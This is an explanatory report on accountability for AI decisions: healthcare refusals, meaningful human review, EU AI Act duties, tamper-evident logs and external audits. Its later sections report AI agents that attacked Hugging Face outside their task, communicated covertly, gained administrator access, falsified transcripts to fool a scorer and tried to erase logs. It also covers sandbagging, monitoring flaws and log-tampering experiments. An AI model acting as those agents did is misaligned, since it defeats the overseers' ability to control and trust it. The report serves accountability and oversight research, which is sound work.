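| Public register entry | Publishes the system's purpose, supplier, human role and appeal route | A plain description, and a contract that allows publication |

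The Joint Committee on Human Rights reports that people are frequently unaware that AI is affecting them. Telling a patient before the decision lets them supply missing information, and telling them in the refusal letter at least lets them appeal. A line in a privacy policy is unlikely to help a patient do either.

A deployer can give reasons for a decision without explaining the model. Even if nobody can say exactly why a model produced a score, an insurer can say which facts it relied on, which rule it applied and what new evidence would change the result. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the credit company had used their data, and that a complex formula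 would not be enough. If the credit company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's right to information against the company's interest in secrecy. This comes close to radical transparency, because the company no longer makes the final decision about what to withhold.

An *appeal* helps only those who make one. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of the appealed refusals. People probably appeal the refusals that look most clearly wrong, so the error rate among the rest should be lower. Nobody knows how much lower, but a deployer could find out by re-examining a random sample of refusals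 that nobody appealed.

The British Medical Association's *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare* also calls for patients and staff to be able to opt out of AI or dispute its decisions. Opting out has little value for a patient if it means a much longer wait, so the deployer would have to keep enough staff to assess people without the model.

*Assessment before use* has to cover the building and the staff as well as the software. Agyei also examines a Google system that screened patients in Thailand for diabetic eye disease. In a study of clinics there, published in 2020, Beede and colleagues found that the system had rejected 21% of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade, partly because the rooms were dim. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong. Testing the software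 on clear photographs would not have revealed this problem.

*Monitoring* is hardest where a model rejects people. A hospital that wrongly turns a patient away may never learn what happened next, so its records will make the model look better than it is. The deployer therefore needs to follow up some of the people it refused. It also needs to measure the right outcome. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as less needy. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions could have missed this bias. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from about 18% to 47%.

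Sir John Lazar added in Ditchley's announcement that organisations must be "equipped to intervene when things go wrong". For a deployer, this means being able to switch the system off and keep treating people the same day.

### One refusal from start to finish

Imagine that a 78-year-old woman breaks her hip and moves to a rehabilitation ward after surgery. Her insurer's model compares her records with those of past patients and predicts that she will need 16 days there. On day 14 the insurer tells her it will stop paying after day 16. She can walk along a corridor, but she lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift and can't climb stairs, which the model doesn't take into account.

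| | Knows | Probably doesn't know | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her home and what she can manage | That a model predicted the length of her stay | Nothing, beyond giving accurate information |
| Clinician | Her condition and progress | How the model reached 16 days | Medical advice and a complete record |
| Insurer (deployer) | The prediction, its own rules and how often appeals succeed | Her home, and how the developer trained the model | Using the model this way, the refusal and the appeal |
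| Developer | The training data, the test results and known weaknesses | This patient, and how strictly the insurer follows predictions | Accurate test results, warnings and repairs |

If the insurer met its duties, it would tell the patient in its letter that a model had predicted 16 days based on her diagnosis, age and medical history, but not her living conditions. It would also name the employee who made the decision and explain how to appeal. It would keep paying until the appeal ended, because a ruling three weeks after she went home would be of little use to her.

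Her clinician would then send a note about the stairs. A second reviewer, who had no part in the refusal, would read it and might approve another nine days. Approval would settle her case, but the same fault could still affect other patients. The insurer would also need to look for other people living alone whose funding it had ended early, contact them and report the problem to the developer. The developer would have to warn its other customers, who may be making the same mistake.

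Responsibility for the original error depends on what each party knew. If the developer had warned that the model ignored living conditions and the insurer relied on it anyway, the insurer is mainly at fault. If the developer knew and didn't warn the insurer, the developer should answer for that, although the insurer could still have asked the obvious question about the living conditions of a patient with a broken hip. The clinician would share some responsibility only if the insurer had asked about the patient's home and the clinician hadn't mentioned the stairs.

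According to Faisal, the Dumfries text requires a human to make any decision to deny someone care. Taken seriously, the principle would have to cover refusals to pay as well. The insurer might reply that it had refused only to pay and that the ward was still free to treat the patient, but the result is the same for a patient who can't afford the bed.

Ranking is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rank 300 patients for 40 places on a treatment programme. The other 260 go without treatment on the programme, although no one has signed a refusal. If the hospital could avoid the principle by calling this a queue, the principle would protect very few people. A clinician should read the cases below the cutoff and be able to move them up, and the hospital should treat a wait with no likely end as a denial.

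The principle, as reported, does not stop a model from *approving* care without a human. Since January 2025, California law has similarly let health insurers use software to help process requests, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse or reduce care as medically unnecessary. This arrangement makes sense because a wrong refusal can seriously harm a patient, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. It also leaves reviewers more time for refusals.

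### Why a human reviewer may add no accountability

ai@cam warns that "human in the loop", the common phrase for having a person involved in an automated decision, can become a superficial form of governance. The person remains nominally responsible but no longer exercises much judgment. This may be worse than having no reviewer, because the organisation can blame an employee who had no real chance of catching the error.

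*Time* is the easiest thing to check. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The software that flagged the claims matched diagnoses with approved tests and was much simpler than a modern AI model, but a doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds whatever software chose it. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 refusals in 20 minutes, while spending 15 minutes on each would take 250 hours, or one seven-hour day for about 36 people. A deployer that promises human decisions has to budget for something closer to the 250 hours.

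Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to an AI system. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%.

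Reviewers therefore need information that doesn't come from the model. They should read the record and note their own view before they see the recommendation. They also need the patient's account and a list of the model's known weaknesses. In the rehabilitation case, a reviewer who saw only "predicted stay: 16 days" would have had no reason to ask about stairs.

Reviewers can have formal *authority* to overrule a model but be unable to use it. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of an algorithm's predictions. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. Applied to a single 16-day stay, a 1% margin would allow a difference of less than four hours. Reviewers must be able to overrule the model without asking a manager, and no one should set a target for how often they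 agree with it.

A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the model could mean that the model is excellent or that no one is reading the files. The deployer can find out which by planting test cases with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should remove these cases before they affect a real patient. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the deployer does not have meaningful human review, even if its policy requires it.

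Human reviewers are still needed for accountability, even though they make mistakes too and may overrule a model that was right. A patient can ask a reviewer to explain a refusal and to reconsider it when new facts emerge, and a regulator can discipline a doctor who never looked at the case. The risk of mistakes is a good reason to monitor overrides and to train reviewers whose changes make outcomes worse.

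### The EU's duties on deployers

The EU AI Act makes several of these duties law for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. They must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. They must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a nominal reviewer is not enough. Public bodies must register their use, and they and some private deployers must assess the effect on people's rights before using the system.

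These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones most of them.

| What applies to deployers | From |
|---|---|
| Ban on certain uses, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, benefits and triage | 2 December 2027 |
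| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A deployer that breaks the act's main duties for high-risk AI could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects them. But this right does not extend to AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. The list covers the use of AI to set health insurance prices and to judge whether someone qualifies for public healthcare, but it doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's refusal of a claim. A private deployer may also be exempt from the high-risk duties for a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless its design changes significantly.

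Until the postponed duties apply, patients in the EU depend more on data protection law, which has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018. An organisation might try to avoid these limits by adding a person who always accepts the model's score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

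### How deployers have responded to existing rules

New York City offers the best evidence on whether deployers tell people about AI when the law requires it. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary of the results and give applicants at least ten business days' notice. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

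*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reported that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because Local Law 144 applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer can say that a recruiter makes the final choice, publish nothing and face no questions. The nominal reviewer thus causes a second problem, because employers can use one to avoid telling applicants about the software at all.

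A later audit suggests that the city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about such software in two years. The city had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because applicants who receive no notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

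The UK has tried a public register. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe a tool, why they use it, what data it needs, how humans oversee it and how people can appeal. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

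The number of records means little without the number of tools in use. When the National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in 2023, 37% of the 87 that replied were using AI, often for more than one purpose. Some of their tools fall outside the standard, which covers only those that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. To show that its entries were complete, a department would have to publish how many AI tools it uses, how many it has left off the register, and why it left out each one.

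## What logs would have to record, and how outsiders could trust them

A system card or a register entry describes how a system is supposed to work. Disputes usually concern what it did on a particular day, and the evidence of that disappears quickly. Staff leave or misremember. The developer replaces the model, and even an unchanged model may not reproduce its original decision when given the same question again. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, and outside investigators could not question it. They had to rely on logs, which are time-ordered records of what a system received, did and produced, and of who changed it.

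Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a system's settings can show what it was able to do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. Zhao's example is a firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. To check this, an outsider needs to know the exact policy, the emails and dates it covers, which records would settle the question and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm should set all of these before anyone looks at the evidence. It matters who writes the records because a company has an interest in what its own log shows.

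### What an entry should contain

| Field | Chat system | Agent that acts through software tools | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | When each message arrived and each answer left | When each action began and ended | Whoever runs the software |
| Version | Model, safety filters and settings | The same, plus each tool and its permissions | Developer for the model, deployer for its own tools |
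| Instructions | The deployer's standing instructions | The task and its limits | Deployer |
| Inputs | The user's message, files and search results | The same, plus whatever each tool returned | Both, if the model runs on the developer's servers |
| Actions | Searches, if any | Every use of a tool, with the recipient, amount or file | Deployer |
| Approvals | Who checked the answer before anyone relied on it | Who approved which action, and when | Deployer |
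| Outputs | The answer as the user saw it | What each action changed | Both for text, deployer for effects |
| Errors | Refusals, timeouts and blocked answers | Failed, refused and repeated attempts | Both |

Log entries for AI agents need more detail because agents take actions as well as write text. An entry reading "email sent" is almost useless if it omits the recipient and the attachment. Zhao notes that a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, leaves such details out of its seven minimum fields.

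For the patient with the broken hip, an entry might show that version 4.2 of the insurer's model used her diagnosis, age and medical history to predict 16 days. Anyone reading it could see that the prediction didn't take her stairs into account. The entry might also show that a named reviewer opened her file at 11:02:00 and confirmed the refusal nine seconds later, at 11:02:09.

The developer may be the only one that knows exactly which model was running under a product name at the time, while the deployer knows what its employee did with the answer. Both logs should use the same reference number for the same event so that someone can later compare them. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no record of its use, so the deployer has to record everything.

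System logs also can't explain why a company trained, released or relied on a model. An outsider would need records of decisions by people:

- *Training changes:* what the developer changed in the data or in the behaviour that training rewards, when, and who approved it.
- *Test runs:* every run the company started, including those it abandoned, with the model version and settings.
- *Release decisions:* who approved the release, which results they had read and who objected.
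- *Overrides:* who switched off a safeguard or overruled a recommendation, and why.

Developers hold most of the records on training and release. Deployers have their own, including records of the tests they ran before buying a system and of each time an employee overruled it.

### The EU's record-keeping rules

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people notice dangerous situations and substantial changes to a system, and help developers and deployers monitor it in use.

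Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For a system that ranks job applicants or emergency patients, the developer has to work out what to record. Zhao objects that a company could satisfy the article and still lack the records needed to settle a particular claim.

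The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Developers have the same duty for the logs they control. Banks and other financial institutions keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires.

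Like the other high-risk duties, these have been postponed until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the Digital Omnibus in July, gives developers and deployers until 2 August 2030 to make older systems meant for public authorities comply.

Six months is a short time to keep logs, since a rejected applicant may take longer than that to discover that software was involved. The July regulation also gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, five years from an infringement to fine the companies it directly oversees. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them four and a half years before that period ended. The AI Office can order these companies to preserve data, and its inspectors can copy or seal records, but these powers can't recover deleted logs.

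Technical standards should supply more detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a European draft from May, has sections on which events to log, how long to store the logs and how to protect them. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) pairs it with ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging. Neither was final in June, and according to Zhao both were still awaiting approval in September.

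### How a log can reveal later changes

Whoever stores a log can usually edit it. Outsiders therefore need the log to be tamper-evident, meaning that they can detect a later change.

The basic tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a 32-byte hash, whether the input is one word or a million pages. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash. An auditor who holds the hash of a log entry can therefore tell whether the company has altered the entry.

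Systems link log entries in a *chain* because sending an auditor a separate hash for every entry would be cumbersome. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which each entry includes a sequence number and the hash of the previous entry. The software calculates the new entry's hash from these two values and the entry's contents. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting 501 breaks the link to 502, and so on to the end of the log.

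*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check caught all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in a chain of this kind. But calculating the hashes required a secret key, which the simulated attacker did not have. A company has the key to its own log, so it could change an entry, recalculate every hash from that point on and produce a chain that passes the check.

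To rule this out, the company has to lodge its latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals. Those 32 bytes reveal practically nothing about the contents of the log, but once they are lodged, the company can't change any earlier entry undetected. A company that lodges a hash every hour has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamping services and public logs among the places to lodge one. It also warns that if the operator runs the only log, people still have to trust the operator.

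To check a single entry in a chain, an outsider has to recalculate every later link up to the lodged hash. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. For eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes. It hashes those in pairs to get two, then hashes the two together to get one, called the root. The company lodges the root.

To prove that entry C is in the log, the company gives the outsider C, the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The outsider hashes C and combines the result with the three supplied hashes, one at a time, in that order. If the final hash matches the lodged root, C was in the log and has not changed.

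Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, which takes 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Sending the hashes of all the entries would take about 33.6 million bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 960 bytes |

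Another short proof can show that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

The web already depends on this method. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached a real website, such as a bank's. In a system called Certificate Transparency, public logs built as Merkle trees record the certificates that issuers create, so the bank can search for certificates it never requested. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates. Most entries in AI logs, however, would have to stay private, so outsiders could confirm that an entry had not changed but could not search for suspicious ones. A company could also give its regulator one root and its auditor a different one, so both should publish the roots they receive.

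### Events that never reach the log

Tamper evidence shows only that nobody has altered a record since the company lodged its hash. The record may have been false when the software wrote it, and it may leave out events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system built on these methods and explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a harness, the software that runs an AI agent and writes its log. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness protected the log with a hash chain, which passed verification in all 28 runs.

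Ordinary software also loses events. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that Dai and colleagues ran unmodified, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests. A company that used SWE-agent could honestly hand over a log that omitted some of what its agent had tried to do.

Careful reading misses many altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, people judging in groups of three spotted 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One AI model spotted 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

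Zhao explains why a company can't solve this by improving its own log. Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, both with permission. If it had also sent a third without permission and left it out of the log, the log would be identical, so a signature or hash couldn't distinguish the two cases.

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. If the log jumps from entry 411 to entry 413, someone has removed an entry or the system has lost one. Gaps in regular "still running" entries similarly reveal periods when nothing was recorded. But neither method can reveal an event that the software never numbered.

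Comparing the log with a record that somebody else wrote is a much stronger check. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. By comparing the log with this ledger, they detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. This is the best evidence available that omissions can be caught, although the researchers ran the ledger themselves in a test environment. With only 84 clean records, the true false-alarm rate could also plausibly be as high as about 3.5%, which would be a nuisance for a company checking thousands of runs a day. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

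Deployers can often get a second record. If a bank uses a model over the internet, the developer's servers may keep a copy of each request. Mail servers, payment systems and patient records also show what reached them. Zhao works through a hypothetical case in which a firm has a log from its agent, a list of permissions from a separate authorisation server, and a record of deliveries from its mail gateway.

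| Email | Agent's log | Permission record | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sent, citing a permission | A person approved this recipient and attachment three seconds earlier | Delivered | Followed the policy |
| Second | Sent after a user clicked "confirm" in the chat | Complete, with no permission | Delivered | Broke the policy |
| Third | Sent, citing no permission | Lost when the firm moved its files | Delivered | Undecidable |
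| Fourth | No entry | No permission | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The second email alone disproves the firm's claim for March. To prove the claim, the firm would have to match every delivery to a permission. Even then, the records could not show whether the person who approved an email had understood it.

All three records in Zhao's example belong to the same firm, so a determined management could falsify them all. A record held by another organisation would be harder for that firm to falsify.

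Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of being in a public log. An organisation could copy this by routing every email, payment or refusal through a gateway that blocks any action without a log entry and a valid approval. This would work only if the agent had no other route to the outside world, which is difficult to guarantee.

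### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running, so the same company had trained the models, set the task and kept the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders tried to establish what had happened. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits in July and August. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis, but METR accepted no payment.

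OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to leave messages on a shared board. This gave the investigators two main sources.

| Record | What it established | What it left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning | About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, and often recognised that it was outside their task | Whether agents had falsified transcripts in ways too subtle to notice |
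| A copy of the message board, with 1.2 million entries that formed over 70,000 messages and files | About 1,200 agents communicated, and some assigned work to others | Whether agents had edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy |

OpenAI at first gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took a random sample of messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that its selection covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR had already seen.

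METR ran its check again on 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93 of them, the likely agent behind six more, and nothing for the last. With a sample of this size, the true share traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, so the set was nearly complete but had gaps. Some gaps came from system resets that had wiped part of an agent's history, and others from transcripts that ended too early.

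This was an example of matching two records in practice. It was possible partly by luck, because the agents had created the second record themselves. It also depended on OpenAI agreeing to two further visits. If the investigation had ended after the first visit, as planned, METR would have published its findings without knowing how much was missing. It learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

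In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, entries showed one command when the agent had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the false entries seemed meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. A hash chain would have preserved those entries. The agents also tried to erase records of past actions by editing log files they could reach. They apparently failed, because a separate mechanism had recorded the transcripts METR read. This is good practical evidence for keeping logs where the system they describe can't write to them.

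Two of the remaining doubts were avoidable. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent saw a clock, then test its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording the time would have added a few bytes to each entry. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought the agents probably had not altered the messages but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had regularly stored hashes of that system's contents elsewhere, the investigators could have checked whether the messages had been changed.

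Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so METR delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These readers made mistakes that METR overlooked for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. METR's counts of agents and messages rest on fairly direct searches, so they deserve more confidence than its account of the motives of the agents under investigation, which relies heavily on AI summaries.

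The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and how training had produced the behaviour. The findings therefore explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI's controls allowed it, which is the central question in California's lawsuit. Answering that question would require the records of human decisions described earlier, such as who approved the test and who saw the first warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically, investigate the worst ones in depth, and let independent researchers do or review the work.

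### Privacy and confidentiality

A log detailed enough to settle disputes also contains a great deal about people's lives. Users tell chat systems about their illnesses and marriages, and an agent's email log includes information about people who never chose to use AI. Logs also contain company secrets, including how companies train and test their models.

European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, while the AI Act sets a minimum period of six months for keeping logs. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats this minimum as a "legal baseline" for deciding when to delete logs. An organisation that wants to keep them longer needs a reason, such as a pending appeal.

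One answer is to separate a log's contents from the proof that the log is genuine. Under the scheme in *aiAuthZ*, the organisation makes old contents permanently unreadable when the retention period ends but keeps the hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the hash chain can still be verified. Years later, a hospital could prove that it had refused treatment 4,000 times and that a named person had reviewed each case, without keeping any medical details. But nobody could then judge whether a particular refusal was right, so the hospital should keep the contents at least until the time for appeals has passed.

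*Redaction* can work in a similar way. With a Merkle tree, a company can disclose one entry and prove it is genuine while showing the others only as hashes. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every entry and lets the operator unlock them one at a time. Hashing does little to protect a very short entry. If the only possible values are "approved" and "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so the software should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Because redaction lets the company choose which entries to open, an outsider needs a say in that choice.

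In a *secure room*, investigators can read everything but take away only what the holder approves. METR worked in roughly this way. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but it controlled what METR could take off the premises. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the published version, and some of the others were paraphrased. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators could no longer look things up after they left the premises, so METR marked several details in the report as unconfirmed.

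The most private option is for the outsider to write a query and the holder of the logs to run it, returning only the result. A regulator could ask a hospital how many refusals a reviewer had confirmed in under ten seconds without seeing any patient's name. METR used a version of this for about 18.8 million further entries in the system that held the message board, working with an OpenAI researcher to confirm that the entries did not look like messages between agents.

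If the hospital runs the query itself, it can leave out records or report the wrong number. The regulator could ask for proof that the records match a root hash filed earlier, and could inspect a few of them in a secure room. It would still have to trust the hospital about anything that was never logged.

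## What outside auditors would need

Hashes, duplicate records and secure reading rooms only help if someone outside the company can use them. Under the White House accord that would be an outside evaluator, but the reported wording doesn't specify what the evaluator may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much higher standard, in which independent experts use confidential company information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper argues that publishing more documents can't replace this, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the details secret and interpreting them takes expertise.

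### Four levels of access

In early 2024, most outside testers of leading models could only send queries and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need to examine a model's internal workings and information about how the developer built and uses it. The table divides queries into two levels because a model can behave very differently with its safeguards switched off.

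| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the product can do something harmful, from a single example | What the model could do without safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
| Queries with safeguards removed | What a thief, or a user who got past the safeguards, could do with the model | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out or the model concealed |
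| Internal model data and fine-tuning | Whether hidden abilities appear, and whether customers are using the model that the auditor tested | Whether staff follow the company's rules |
| Company documents, logs and staff | How the company made its decisions and whether its controls work in practice | Events that nobody recorded or mentioned |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes queries as the minimum for any informative audit because they provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. For frontier models, the results can differ from how the system behaves in practice, despite the paper's claim that they are guaranteed to match. A developer can change the model's filters the day after the audit, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

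*Removing the safeguards* lets auditors estimate the worst case. Some developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which rarely refuse a request. If even this version can't write working attack code, the public has less to fear from someone who steals the model. But the test can underestimate the model if the auditors aren't skilled at drawing out its abilities, or if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

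With *internal data*, auditors can look for signs of sandbagging in the signals inside the model as it runs. They can also fine-tune a copy, training it a little further on the task in question. If a little extra training produces a dangerous skill, the model probably had most of that skill already.

*Documents, logs and staff* can reveal faults outside the model. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. Changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying Claude would not have exposed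 it, because the fault was in the monitoring system.

Auditors would need early access to a model as well as deep access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo has an interest in making it, since it tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do more work inside developers.

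How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives wrong drug doses can learn a lot just by querying it. Checking a claim that a developer's agents can't escape its monitoring requires access to the developer's documents, logs and staff.

### How much a clean result proves

One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but a run of safe answers is much weaker evidence that it can't, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests.

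Suppose an auditor tries 300 attacks on a model and none succeeds. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero.

If a model passes every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. To show that a model fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If users make a million such attempts a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100.

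Short questions are cheap enough to ask 30,000 times. Agent tests cost more because they are longer, and 30,000 of them at $10 each would cost $300,000. An auditor who can afford only 300 should publish the 1% limit next to the result, so that readers don't take a test that found no failures as proof that there are none.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to a single test than to 300 independent ones. Real attackers don't choose their methods at random, and once one finds a method that works, others can copy it. For deliberate misuse, the 1% figure therefore applies only to the auditor's set of attacks and can't predict how often a determined criminal will succeed.

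### Searching logs as well as sampling them

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events in a log. Suppose 100 entries in a log of a million record an agent doing something forbidden. An auditor who reads 300 entries at random has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one of them, or 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300.

For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would have to read about 29,500 entries. At two minutes each, that would take nearly 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

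The auditor should therefore search the log too, for example for failed logins, deleted files or messages to unknown addresses. If a search picks out 2,000 entries, including 80 of the 100 bad ones, reading 300 of those 2,000 at random would turn up about 12 bad entries on average. To search effectively, the auditor needs the whole log, tools that can handle it, and enough knowledge of the company's systems to recognize unusual entries.

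A search finds only what the auditor thought to look for, so auditors still need to sample. Sampling is good at exposing large gaps, as METR's random sample of messages showed in the Hugging Face investigation.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe three weeks of queries or three years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They give only rough cost estimates.

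| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can't detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries with and without safeguards, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed models | $300,000 to $600,000 |
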